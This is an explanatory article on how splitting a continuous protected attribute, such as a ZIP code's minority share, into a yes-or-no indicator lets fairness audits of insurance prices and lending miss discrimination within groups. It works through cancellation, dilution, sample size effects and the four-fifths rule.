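# Thresholding continuous protected attributes: how a yes-or-no race or ethnicity indicator can hide discrimination within groups

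## What does it mean to threshold a protected attribute, and why do auditors do it?

Car insurers in the United States set their prices partly by where a driver lives. To find out whether an insurer charges more in areas where ethnic minorities live, an auditor can collect its quotes for the same imaginary driver in many ZIP codes (US postal areas). The auditor then compares the average quote in ZIP codes where at least 50% of residents belong to ethnic or racial minorities with the average in the rest. This replaces each ZIP code's minority share, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, with a yes or a no. Statisticians call this step thresholding, or binarising, and researchers who study the fairness of algorithms routinely apply it to race, age and other characteristics that they receive as numbers.

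Thresholding makes the comparison simple, but a line at 40% or 60% would sort the ZIP codes differently and might change the result. The comparison also misses differences between ZIP codes on the same side of the line. Even if the insurer charges far more in a ZIP code that is 95% minority than in one that is 55%, both quotes go into the same average.

In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) analysed real data of this type, obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. The data are 98,441 quotes, all for a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry 13,000 miles a year. Because the driver's profile never changes, differences between one insurer's quotes come from geography.

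### The terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, ethnicity or age, on which the law or an audit forbids or limits unequal treatment. Let A stand for its value (here the minority share of a ZIP code) and Y for the outcome (here the quoted price). The cutoff c is the value of A at which the auditor splits the data. The indicator D is the resulting yes-or-no variable: D = 1 where A ≥ c, and D = 0 where A < c. The gap is the difference in average outcome between the two groups:

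G(c) = E[Y | A ≥ c] − E[Y | A < c]

Here E[Y | …] means the average of Y over the cases that meet the condition after the bar. If the average quote is 1,150 dollars for cases above the 50% line and 1,060 dollars for cases below it, the gap is 90 dollars. The insurer passes if the gap stays within the tolerance, which is the largest gap the audit accepts. Some audits use a ratio instead. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) define the "80% rule" as the requirement that the disadvantaged group receive the favourable outcome at least 0.8 times as often as the other group.

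Demographic parity requires that outcomes have the same distribution whatever the protected attribute. For every price y, and for any two values a and a′ of the attribute:

P(Y ≤ y | A = a) = P(Y ≤ y | A = a′)

Demographic parity is stricter than a gap of zero. An insurer that quotes 1,100 dollars everywhere below the line and an even mix of 900 and 1,300 dollars above it has no gap but still violates demographic parity.

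Insurers defend higher prices in minority areas by pointing to a higher risk of accidents there. Conditional parity takes that defence into account, since it makes the same requirement only among cases that are alike in permitted factors Z:

P(Y ≤ y | A = a, Z = z) = P(Y ≤ y | A = a′, Z = z)

For Z, Ritov and colleagues used the dollars that insurers paid out on liability claims per insured car in each ZIP code. They use graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 to show how much the permitted factors matter. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more competitive departments. The choice of Z can also make the test meaningless. ZIP code is a good proxy for race in segregated areas, so an auditor who accepts the ZIP code itself as a permitted factor has excused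 the difference under investigation.

An auditor can apply either kind of parity to the minority share itself or to the indicator. Parity on the minority share guarantees parity on every indicator made from it, but parity on one indicator does not guarantee parity on the minority share.

### Areas, probabilities and measurements

Auditors threshold numbers of quite different kinds, and the phrase "within a group" changes its meaning accordingly.

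Minority share is a property of an area, so a within-group disparity is a difference between places on the same side of the 50% line, such as a ZIP code that is 55% minority and one that is 95%. The ProPublica data contains quotes for the same hypothetical teacher in every ZIP code, so it cannot show whether a Black driver and a white driver on the same street would pay different prices. An insurer could treat neighbours identically and still charge minority drivers more on average because of where they live. It could also charge the same prices in every ZIP code and still discriminate between individuals, which a comparison of areas would not detect.

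Estimating what individual customers pay from ZIP code data requires extra assumptions. Ritov and colleagues made such an estimate for one company, Garrison Property and Casualty, using the proportions of non-Hispanic white and other residents in each ZIP code. They had to assume that the company insures the same number of cars in every ZIP code, which they call "clearly unrealistic". Under this assumption, white customers pay on average 1.54 dollars less than the risk in their area would predict, and minority customers pay 1.65 dollars more, with standard deviations of 25.7 and 29.2 dollars. The calculation assigns the same premium to all residents of a ZIP code, so the difference of about three dollars between the groups comes entirely from where people live.

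Many companies hold no record of their customers' race, so auditors estimate how likely each customer is to belong to a given group, usually from surname and address. This estimate is called a proxy probability. An auditor might then apply a threshold, counting everyone with a probability of at least 0.8 as Hispanic. A lower probability means the auditor is less certain that a customer is Hispanic, not that the customer is less Hispanic. If outcomes differ between customers at 0.82 and those at 0.99, unequal treatment is one possible reason. Another is that the customers at 0.82 include more people who are not Hispanic (about 18 in 100, if the estimates are accurate). Customers at 0.82 and 0.99 may also live in different neighbourhoods.

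Skin tone is a physical measurement that an instrument or a human rater makes on a scale from light to dark. An auditor of face-analysis software splits the scale into "lighter" and "darker" groups. A within-group disparity here is a difference between people whose skin tones differ, such as a higher error rate for the darkest faces in the "darker" group than for the rest of that group. Lighting and cameras add error to the measurement, but unlike minority share, it describes the individual. Age also describes the individual and is usually measured more exactly.

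### Thresholding and merging

Merging several ethnic groups into one category is another way to produce a yes-or-no variable. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset from a fire department's 2003 promotion exams, which records 118 candidates as Black, white or Hispanic. Researchers usually combine the Black and Hispanic candidates into "non-white", which gives 68 white and 50 non-white candidates. A tutorial for the AIF360 fairness toolkit, *tutorial medical expenditure*, likewise builds a race variable with "Whites" as the privileged class.

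Merging categories involves no cutoff, because the categories have no order. It can hide a difference between Black and Hispanic candidates, but anyone with the original records can still compare the two groups. A continuous attribute has no ready-made subgroups, and the auditor could have put the cutoff anywhere. Some studies use both merging and thresholding. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023) merges law students into white and non-white groups in one dataset and, in another, groups communities by whether most residents are white.

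When auditors threshold minority share, they first add Black, Hispanic, Asian and other minority residents together, then apply a cutoff to the total. If a mostly Black ZIP code and a mostly Asian one each have a minority share of 60%, no cutoff can distinguish them.

### Why two groups

Auditors threshold protected attributes partly for legal reasons. Anti-discrimination law works with categories of people, and some statutes set the cutoff for age themselves. A complaint also needs a comparison. In an example from Ritov and colleagues, a woman who alleges sex discrimination at a consulting firm compares herself with the men who hold the same position. The statistical measures follow this pattern. Le Quy and colleagues note that researchers treat demographic parity as the counterpart of disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

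A difference between two groups is also easier to report than a curve of prices against minority share, because it fits in a headline such as "Drivers in mostly minority areas pay 90 dollars more". FairLens' *COMPAS Recidivism*, a worked example in the documentation for a program that checks data for bias, splits up continuous attributes to make the results "more interpretable". It puts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), so readability alone does not require exactly two groups.

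Software gives auditors a stronger reason to reduce an attribute to two values. Bian and You found that most existing fairness measures work only for a single protected attribute, usually one with two values. They warn that reducing an attribute with many values to two may fail to capture the level of discrimination precisely. An analyst with a continuous attribute will often binarise it just to get a standard toolkit to run. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for thresholding. They call fairness for continuous attributes "underexplored" and propose a threshold to convert the problem into one that existing methods can handle.

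A better reason to threshold is that the sample may be small. Suppose an auditor has 200 ZIP codes, and prices vary between them with a standard deviation of 150 dollars. With two groups of 100, the standard error of the gap in average price (its typical error from chance) is 150 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 21 dollars. With ten bands of 20 ZIP codes, the standard error of the difference between any two bands is about 47 dollars, so a true difference of 50 dollars would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it treats everyone in a group as interchangeable, which is the assumption that an audit of a continuous attribute ought to test.

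These reasons explain why auditors want two groups, but only the statutes that set an age cutoff specify where the threshold goes.

### Cutoffs in research data

The Communities and Crime dataset shows how loosely researchers choose thresholds. It combines the 1990 US census with police and crime data for 1,994 communities, and the usual task is to predict the rate of violent crime. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists more than two dozen fairness studies that use it. According to Le Quy and colleagues, researchers typically make race binary by splitting the variable racepctblack, "the percentage of the population that is African American", at 0.06, which puts 1,038 communities in one group and 956 in the other. Le Quy and colleagues give no reason for this threshold. An earlier survey, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), also gives it, as a "percentage of the African-American population"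 greater than 0.06.

A reader would naturally take 0.06 to mean 6% of residents. It means about 3%. The documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) explains that the dataset's creators rescaled every numeric variable to run from 0 to 1, and set all values more than three standard deviations above the mean to 1. The original percentages are in a companion file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), where the Black share has a mean of 9.34% and a standard deviation of 14.25 points. The top of the rescaled variable therefore lies near 9.34 + 3 × 14.25, or 52% of residents, and 0.06 of that is 3.1%. The medians agree with this reading: 0.06 in the rescaled file, 2.87% in the original. (The companion file covers 2,215 communities, so the conversion is approximate.)

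The 0.06 cutoff is thus the median, which explains why the groups are nearly equal in size. Equal groups help statistical precision, but the cutoff has little to do with what most people would call a Black community, since a community can exceed it with about one Black resident in 32. Le Quy and colleagues nevertheless describe the communities above the cutoff as "dominated by" Black residents, and count 115 of the 122 high-crime communities among them.

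Other studies of the same data draw the line elsewhere:

- *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) cuts the white, Black, Asian and Hispanic shares each at the median, which makes eight overlapping groups. In the original percentages the Asian median is 1.23% of residents and the white median 90.35%.
- *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019) counts a community as minority if its "fraction of African-American residents" exceeds 0.5. If the experiment used the rescaled file, that line falls near 26% of residents, not at half.
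- *FairReweighing* (2025) groups communities by whether they are "white dominant". On the rescaled white share, a cutoff of 0.5 would correspond to roughly 67% of residents.
- *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) reports groups of 1,032 and 962 communities, formed from the African-American share, and states no cutoff alongside them.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, put a community in one group if its percentage of Black residents was higher than its percentages of white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents, rather than using a fixed cutoff. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's documentation, the variables they name for this, such as blackPerCap and whitePerCap, are per-capita incomes, and comparing the rescaled values of those two "would not be meaningful". If the experiment used the variables named in its appendix,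 the split into 227 and 1,767 communities reflects relative incomes, not racial make-up.

Researchers can use these data without thresholding them. For example, *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) keeps four racial shares continuous, along with six variables for age, foreign birth and language.

Bo and colleagues explain clearly how they set their cutoffs, which many researchers in this area do not. They predicted crime rates in the wards (voting districts) of Bristol, in England, and tested whether the prediction error differed between wards with a high and a low share of each of several racial and religious groups. For each group, they set the cutoff halfway between the smallest and largest share. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it depends only on the two most extreme wards. If one ward has a 30% share and the shares in all the others run from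 0 to 10%, the cutoff is 15% and the "high" group consists of a single ward. In the original US percentages, where the Black share runs from 0 to 96.67%, the midpoint rule would put the cutoff at 48%, about seventeen times the median.

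## How does the measured gap depend on the cutoff?

Researchers have split the Communities and Crime data at a Black share of about 3% of residents and at about 26%. Both cutoffs summarise the same underlying pattern, which is the average outcome at each value of the attribute:

m(a) = E[Y | A = a]

In the car insurance case, m(a) is the average quote in ZIP codes with minority share a, so m(55%) is the average quote where 55% of residents belong to minorities. The average-outcome curve plots these averages against the minority share. Its height depends on the insurer's prices, and the auditor's cutoff only determines which parts of the curve are averaged together.

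### From the curve to the gap

Let p(a) be the density of the minority share, meaning the fraction of areas per percentage point at share a, and let F(c) be the fraction of areas below the cutoff. Write H for the average outcome above the cutoff and L for the average below it. The average outcome in a group equals the average of the curve over the areas in that group, so:

H(c) = E[m(A) | A ≥ c] = (∫ m(a) p(a) da over a ≥ c) / (1 − F(c))

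L(c) = E[m(A) | A < c] = (∫ m(a) p(a) da over a < c) / F(c)

G(c) = H(c) − L(c)

The gap therefore depends on the shape of the curve, the number of areas at each minority share, and the cutoff. An insurer could use identical prices in two states and show a gap in only one, because the states have different mixes of areas.

The gap changes with the cutoff for most price patterns, but in two simple cases it stays the same. If the curve is flat, the gap is zero at every cutoff. If the price rises by 1 dollar for each percentage point and areas are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the gap is always 50 dollars. At a cutoff of 20%, for example, the areas above it have an average share of 60% and those below it 10%. At a cutoff of 80%, the averages are 90% and 40%.

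### How fast the gap changes

Suppose the auditor raises the cutoff slightly, by dc. A fraction p(c)dc of all areas then moves from the upper group to the lower one, and the average outcome in these areas is m(c). If m(c) is below the upper average, H rises when they leave, by p(c)dc × (H − m(c))/(1 − F). If m(c) is above the lower average, L rises when they arrive, by p(c)dc × (m(c) − L)/F. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the slope of the gap:

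G′(c) = p(c) × [(H − m(c))/(1 − F(c)) − (m(c) − L)/F(c)]

The gap changes quickly as the cutoff moves if many areas lie close to the cutoff, since p(c) is large there. It also changes quickly if one group is small, because moving a few areas into or out of a small group changes its average a lot.

Rearranging the bracket shows that, as the cutoff rises, the gap grows when m(c) is less than F × H + (1 − F) × L and shrinks when m(c) is greater. At the median, this expression equals the midpoint between the two group averages. So raising a median cutoff widens the gap if areas just above it pay less than that midpoint, and narrows the gap if they pay more.

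### Cancellation

A hypothetical insurer's prices follow accident risk, except for a surcharge in some areas. The outcome is now the risk-adjusted excess premium, which is the quote minus the premium that the area's risk predicts. The areas are divided equally among four bands of minority share (0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and 75–100%) and spread evenly within each band. The average excess premiums in the four bands are $0, $60, $0 and $60.

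- At a 25% cutoff, the lower group averages 0 dollars and the upper group (60 + 0 + 60)/3 = 40 dollars, so the gap is 40 dollars.
- At 50%, both groups average 30 dollars and the gap is zero.
- At 75%, the lower group averages (0 + 60 + 0)/3 = 20 dollars and the upper group 60 dollars, which again makes a gap of 40 dollars.

The insurer surcharges half of all areas, including every area in the top band, but an audit with a 50% cutoff finds no difference between the two groups. Each group contains one band with a surcharge and one without, so the averages match.

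The slope formula shows how the gap changes between these cutoffs. Just above 25%, m(c) is 60 dollars, H is 40 and L is 0. The areas are spread evenly, so p is 0.01 per percentage point and the slope is 0.01 × [(40 − 60)/0.75 − (60 − 0)/0.25], or about −2.67 dollars per point. By a cutoff of 30%, the gap has fallen from 40 to about 29 dollars. If the tolerance is 25 dollars, the insurer passes at every cutoff from about 32% to 68%, not only at 50%.

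The table compares this pattern with two others, again with equal numbers of areas in each band.

| Excess premium in the four bands, lowest minority share first (dollars) | Gap at 25% | Gap at 50% | Gap at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 0, 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60, 0, 0, 60 | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 60 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

In the second row, the insurer surcharges the areas with the lowest and highest minority shares. An auditor who calculates the gap correctly would report that areas with more minority residents pay 40 dollars less if the cutoff is 25%, but 40 dollars more if it is 75%.

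Using more groups helps, but the results can still mislead. Altman (1991) noted in *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter about cancer research, that many statisticians prefer three or more groups because these can reveal non-linear trends. Three equal groups work well for the second row, where the averages are 45, 0 and 45 dollars. In the first row, the averages are 15, 30 and 45 dollars, so the auditor would see a difference that the 50% cutoff concealed but would describe an alternating surcharge as a steady rise.

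Curves that change direction occur in real data. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, tested 612 people on health literacy, scored from 0 to 9, and on how accurately they read food labels. Accuracy rose with literacy up to a score of about 6 and then declined. Their fitted curve gives people who scored 9 about the same accuracy as people who scored 4, if their nutrition knowledge is equal. When the researchers split the scores into "low" (6 or less) and "high" (7 or more), the share of the variation in accuracy that literacy explained fell from 8.8% to 2.0%. They reported that a two-group analysis has zero power to detect the bend. The study is not about discrimination, but the same arithmetic applies when a protected attribute is split at a cutoff.

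Ritov and colleagues noted that demographic parity permits unequal treatment within segments of a population if the disparities "cancel out" on average, and they considered this rare in practice. They were writing about segments such as university departments, but exact cancellation across a cutoff would also require a coincidence. Partial cancellation that brings the gap within the tolerance would require much less of one.

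### Why a curve that never falls cannot cancel

Many people who suspect discrimination expect prices to rise with the minority share, or at least never to fall. If they are right, the true gap can be zero only if the price curve is flat.

If m(a) never falls as a rises, and both groups contain some areas, then the measured gap G(c) = H − L cannot be negative. Every area above the cutoff has an average outcome of at least m(c), and every area below it has an average outcome of at most m(c), so H ≥ m(c) ≥ L.

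If the gap is exactly zero, H and L must both equal m(c). The values in the upper group are all at least m(c), so their average can equal m(c) only if every one of them does. Likewise, every value in the lower group must equal m(c). The curve is therefore flat across the minority shares that occur in the data. For a curve that never rises, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

A true gap of zero thus means that the curve is either flat or rises in some places and falls in others. But a curve that rises and falls can still have a nonzero gap at every cutoff. For example, excess premiums of 0, 10, 0 and 60 dollars give gaps of about 23, 25 and 57 dollars at the three cutoffs.

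Some cutoff must give a gap of zero if both ends of the curve lie above the overall average, or both lie below it. With a very low cutoff, the lower group contains only the areas with the smallest minority shares, and the gap is close to the overall average minus m at the bottom end. With a very high cutoff, the gap is close to m at the top end minus the overall average. If both ends are above average, the gap is therefore negative at the low cutoff and positive at the high one. Provided areas are spread continuously, the gap changes smoothly between the two and must pass through zero. An auditor who searched for a cutoff with no gap would find one for any U-shaped or hump-shaped pattern of this kind.

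### Dilution

An insurer whose prices never fall as the minority share rises can still pass an audit, because audits accept small gaps. In the last row of the table, only areas with minority shares above 75% pay the 60-dollar surcharge. The gaps are 20, 30 and 60 dollars at the 25%, 50% and 75% cutoffs, so with a tolerance of 25 dollars the insurer passes only at the 25% cutoff. That cutoff shrinks the gap without any price differences canceling, because it averages the surcharged band with two bands that pay no surcharge.

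For a surcharge of fixed size, the gap has a simple form:

gap = surcharge × (fraction of the upper group that pays it − fraction of the lower group that pays it)

At a 25% cutoff, one-third of the upper group and none of the lower group pay the surcharge, so the measured gap is 60 × 1/3 = 20 dollars. By the same formula, if the test tolerates a gap of up to 25 dollars, the insurer could charge the top band up to 50 dollars extra and pass at a 50% cutoff, or up to 75 dollars extra and pass at a 25% cutoff.

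Dilution may be worse in practice than equal bands suggest, because areas with very high minority shares can be scarce. Suppose the four bands contain 400, 300, 200 and 100 of 1,000 areas. At the 50% cutoff, 100 of the 300 areas in the upper group are now surcharged, and the gap drops from 30 to 20 dollars. The insurer passes at two of the three cutoffs instead of one, although no area's price has changed. The differences in the first row of the table also no longer cancel exactly. The lower group averages about 26 dollars and the upper group 20, so areas above 50% appear to pay about 6 dollars less.

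When an insurer with a real surcharge passes the audit, dilution is a more likely explanation than cancellation. Dilution can occur whenever the audit has a tolerance and a group mixes surcharged areas with others, while cancellation occurs only if the price pattern reverses direction. A smaller tolerance would catch more cases of dilution but not exact cancellation, because a gap of zero passes at any tolerance.

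### The size of the groups

Many audits use a significance test to ask whether chance alone could have produced the gap. The cutoff affects this test in another way, because it determines how many areas fall in each group. If prices vary within each group with a standard deviation of σ, and the groups contain n₁ and n₀ areas, the test statistic is:

z = gap / (σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most -1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when there is no true difference.

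Suppose an auditor has 1,000 areas, a standard deviation of 100 dollars and a gap of 40 dollars. With 250 areas above the cutoff and 750 below, the standard error is 7.30 dollars and z is about 5.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 20 areas above and 980 below, the standard error is 22.59 dollars and z is about 1.8, so the same gap is no longer significant. The gap would have to be about 44 dollars to be significant with 20 areas above the cutoff, but only about 14 dollars with 250. If the true gap were 40 dollars, an auditor with only 20 areas above the cutoff would miss it more than half the time.

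The gap and the z value can move in opposite directions. If a price rises steadily with a normally distributed attribute, moving the cutoff from the median to the 90th percentile makes the gap about 22% larger, because the upper group now contains only extreme cases. But z falls by about 27%, because that group is so small. An auditor who looked only at z would see weaker evidence of a difference and miss that the measured gap had grown.

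Statisticians in health research describe this loss as wasted data. In *Checking assumptions*, Cost, Unternaehrer and colleagues (2026) explain that when two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.4, splitting one at the median weakens the test as much as discarding 36% of the data. They add that the loss grows as the split moves away from the mean. For a weak relationship, using a cutoff that only 10% of cases exceed has the same effect as discarding about two-thirds of the data.

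Small samples can also exaggerate a relationship. Morera and colleagues describe simulations in which earlier researchers drew samples of 300 cases from two variables with a true correlation of 0.10. Splitting one of the variables increased the measured correlation in more than 28% of the samples. Cost and colleagues quote a stronger claim, that where cut-points are placed can turn a zero correlation into a rising or falling pattern. This cannot happen with the true averages and a single cutoff, because if the outcome and attribute are unrelated, the curve is flat and the gap is zero at every cutoff. In a sample, though, chance produces small gaps that vary with the cutoff, and an analyst who tries many cutoffs can pick the most striking gap.

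Medical statisticians object in particular to choosing a cutoff from the data. Altman's letter criticised a method that did this, and he insisted that researchers choose their groups without examining the results. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, warns against choosing the cutoff with the smallest p-value. These warnings concern researchers who want to find an effect. Auditors who try many cutoffs also need to correct for the number of tests. A company that audits itself has the opposite incentive and could choose the cutoff with the smallest gap.

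Large samples create a different difficulty, because they can make small gaps statistically significant. With 10,000 customers in two equal groups and a standard deviation of 100 dollars, a gap of 5 dollars gives a z of 2.5, which is significant, though few people would call 5 dollars a serious overcharge. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, relied on a ratio because its sample ran into the thousands, which was enough to make even minor differences significant.

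### The four-fifths rule

The 80% rule comes from American employment regulation, where it is called the four-fifths rule. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for the group with the lower rate.

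The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. Under its full text, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar employers.

Computer scientists adopted the four-fifths rule's 0.8 threshold but often left out the rule's exceptions. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) restated the rule as a property of a dataset and noted that this definition covers only two classes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) likewise counts any ratio below 0.80 as a failure of the rule. An auditor who applies the rule to a minority share has to choose the cutoff that divides the share into two classes.

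The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. On July 31, the government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing the proposal. An employment lawyer quoted by the human-resources association SHRM in June pointed out that the Justice Department's opinion did not itself change the statute or the regulations, and that private plaintiffs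 could still sue.

Cancellation and dilution affect the rule's ratio much as they affect a gap. Suppose a lender approves 80%, 50%, 80% and 50% of applicants in four equal bands of neighbourhood minority share, from lowest to highest. The approval rate above the cutoff, divided by the rate below it, is 0.75 at a 25% cutoff, 1.00 at 50% and 0.71 at 75%. The lender passes only at 50%, where the averages cancel. If it approves 80% in the first three bands and 50% in the last, the ratios are 0.88, 0.81 and 0.63. Because of dilution, the lender now passes at 25% and 50%, although its approval rate is 30 percentage points lower in the top band than in the others.

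The ratio H/L is exactly 1 wherever the gap is zero, so it also cannot detect differences that cancel out. It handles dilution differently from a fixed tolerance because the permitted shortfall is 20% of the higher rate, which changes with the cutoff. For the lender with the alternating pattern, the permitted shortfall is 16 percentage points at the 25% cutoff, 13 at 50% and 14 at 75%.

The ratio also depends on the overall level of the outcome. Approval rates of 80% and 65% differ by 15 points, as do rates of 40% and 25%, but the first pair passes with a ratio of 0.81 and the second fails with 0.63. Counting refusals instead of approvals changes the ratio again. The lender that passes with approval rates of 80% and 65% refuses 20% of one group and 35% of the other, a refusal rate 1.75 times as high.

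Ratios are a poor way to compare prices. If an insurer quotes 1,000 dollars below the cutoff and 1,060 dollars above it, the lower price is 94% of the higher one, which easily passes a four-fifths test even without any dilution. For excess premiums, the ratio also requires division by zero when the lower group averages 0 dollars.

A ratio without a significance test is also unreliable in small groups. Suppose each applicant has a 50% chance of getting a loan, whatever their neighbourhood, and only 20 applicants live above the cutoff. If 7 or fewer of them get a loan, the ratio falls below 0.8, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. With 250 applicants above the cutoff, the ratio would fall below 0.8 in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

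To avoid such false alarms, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. At extreme cutoffs, this test can miss a large gap because few applicants fall on one side. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants the approval rate is 50% below the cutoff and 35% above it, a ratio of 0.70. With 250 applicants above the cutoff, z is about 4.1 and the lender fails. With 20 above it and the same approval rates, z is about 1.3 and the lender passes.

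## Why can a test pass while treatment differs inside each group?

If prices have the same distribution at every minority share, they also have the same distribution on both sides of every cutoff. Each side combines areas that all have this price distribution, so the combined group has it too. In general, if the outcome Y is independent of the attribute A, then Y is independent of any function of A, including the indicator D.

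The reverse does not hold. In the four-band example, with surcharges of 0, 60, 0 and 60 dollars, suppose every area pays the surcharge of its band. Half of the areas above the 50% line pay 60 dollars and half pay nothing, and the same is true below the line. The two groups have the same distribution of surcharges as well as the same average, so Y is independent of D, even though an area's minority share completely determines its surcharge.

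One car insurer failed Ritov and colleagues' test when they used the minority share itself, but passed when they converted that share to a yes-or-no indicator at some cutoffs. They concluded, "Thresholding tolerates discrimination within subgroups". The price Y can depend on the protected attribute A without depending on f(A), where f is a function such as a threshold. Their accompanying formula applies f to the price instead of the protected attribute, which appears to be a slip.

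A fail is therefore more informative than a pass. If prices differ across one cutoff by more than chance can explain, demographic parity on the minority share does not hold, so an insurer that fails at 50% still violates it even if it passes at 60%. A pass at one cutoff can occur whether prices are equal everywhere or differ widely within the groups on each side of it.

### How much variation the gap leaves out

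The variance of the average-outcome curve, Var(m(A)), is the average squared distance between the curve and the overall average outcome, M. Any cutoff divides it into three parts:

Var(m(A)) = F(1 − F)G² + F × V₀ + (1 − F) × V₁

Here F is the fraction of areas below the cutoff, G is the gap, and V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the curve among the areas below and above the cutoff. The first term is the variation between the two groups. Since M = F × L + (1 − F) × H, we have H − M = F × G and M − L = (1 − F) × G. Squaring these distances and weighting them by group size gives (1 − F)F²G² + F(1 − F)²G², which simplifies to F(1 − F)G². The other two terms are the within-group disparity, and the gap contains no information about them.

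In the alternating example, each band is 30 dollars above or below the overall average of 30 dollars, so the total variance is 900. The 50% cutoff captures none of it. The 25% and 75% cutoffs each capture 0.25 × 0.75 × 40² = 300 and leave 600 inside the groups. The table adds three other patterns, again with equal numbers of areas in each band.

| Excess premium in the four bands (dollars) | Total variance | Captured at 25% | Captured at 50% | Captured at 75% |
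|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 0, 60 | 900 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 60, 0, 0, 60 | 900 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0, 0, 0, 60 | 675 | 75 | 225 | 675 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 500 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

Only one cutoff in the table captures everything, and it does so because it falls exactly where the surcharge begins. Even for a steady rise, the best of the three cutoffs leaves a fifth of the variance inside the groups. (For a smooth straight line with areas spread evenly, the best cutoff leaves a quarter.)

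At a 25% cutoff, the alternating surcharge and the steady rise both produce a gap of 40 dollars, but the variance within the groups is 600 for one and 200 for the other. An auditor who knows only the gap cannot tell these insurers apart. Setting a tolerance for the gap does not help, because it limits only the variance between the groups. With a median cutoff and a tolerance of 25 dollars, an insurer that passes has a between-group variance of at most 0.25 × 25², or about 156, but its within-group variance could be any size.

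*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* uses the total variance itself as a penalty during training, with a model's prediction as the outcome, and calls it DPVar. DPVar is zero exactly when the average prediction is the same at every value of the attribute, and calculating it requires no cutoff.

### What a zero gap at every cutoff proves

Passing the test at one cutoff proves little, but if the gap is exactly zero at every cutoff, the average-outcome curve must be flat. The proof has three steps.

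1. Since H − M = F × G, a zero gap at cutoff c means that the areas above c have an average outcome of M. Their deviations from M therefore add up to zero: ∫ (m(a) − M) p(a) da = 0 over a ≥ c.
2. The same holds at any higher cutoff d. Subtracting the second integral from the first leaves only the areas between c and d, whose deviations must also add up to zero. The band from c to d therefore has an average outcome of exactly M.
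3. This is true of every band, however narrow. If a curve without jumps were above M at some minority share where areas exist, it would stay above M throughout a narrow band around that share, and the band's average would exceed M. That contradicts step 2, so the curve is flat.

If the curve can jump, it might still differ from M at isolated minority shares, but the areas with those shares make up a zero fraction of all areas. Mathematicians call this "flat almost everywhere". In a finite dataset, the argument requires only subtraction, because the areas with a given minority share are the ones between a cutoff just below that share and a cutoff just above it.

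*Functional Generalized Empirical Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2022) traces a more general result to Bierens (1982). A condition on the average at each value of a variable is equivalent to infinitely many conditions on overall averages, one for each way of weighting the cases. The proof above shows that for a single attribute, weights of 0 below a cutoff and 1 above it are enough.

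The proof extends from averages to whole distributions. For any price y, we can replace the price with a yes-or-no outcome, whether the quote is at most y dollars. The average of this outcome at minority share a is P(Y ≤ y | A = a). If the two groups have the same price distribution at every cutoff, the gap in this outcome is always zero, so the probability does not vary with a. This holds for every y, which establishes demographic parity. The same argument among areas with the same accident risk establishes conditional parity.

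Equal averages at every cutoff do not establish this stronger conclusion, because prices could still be more spread out in some areas than in others. Researchers disagree about whether that matters. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines disparity as a distance between whole distributions, because a model can treat two groups differently even when their means are equal. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* argues that a lender may want only comparable average credit scores, and that requiring identical distributions can reduce accuracy for no benefit. The stricter standard has some appeal for car insurance, because a driver quoted $1,300 gains nothing from a $900 quote in a neighbouring ZIP code.

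### Why small gaps at every cutoff prove less

In practice, auditors use a limited number of cutoffs and accept small gaps, and both weaken the result. If the gap is exactly zero at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, all ten bands have the same average price, but prices could still vary within a band.

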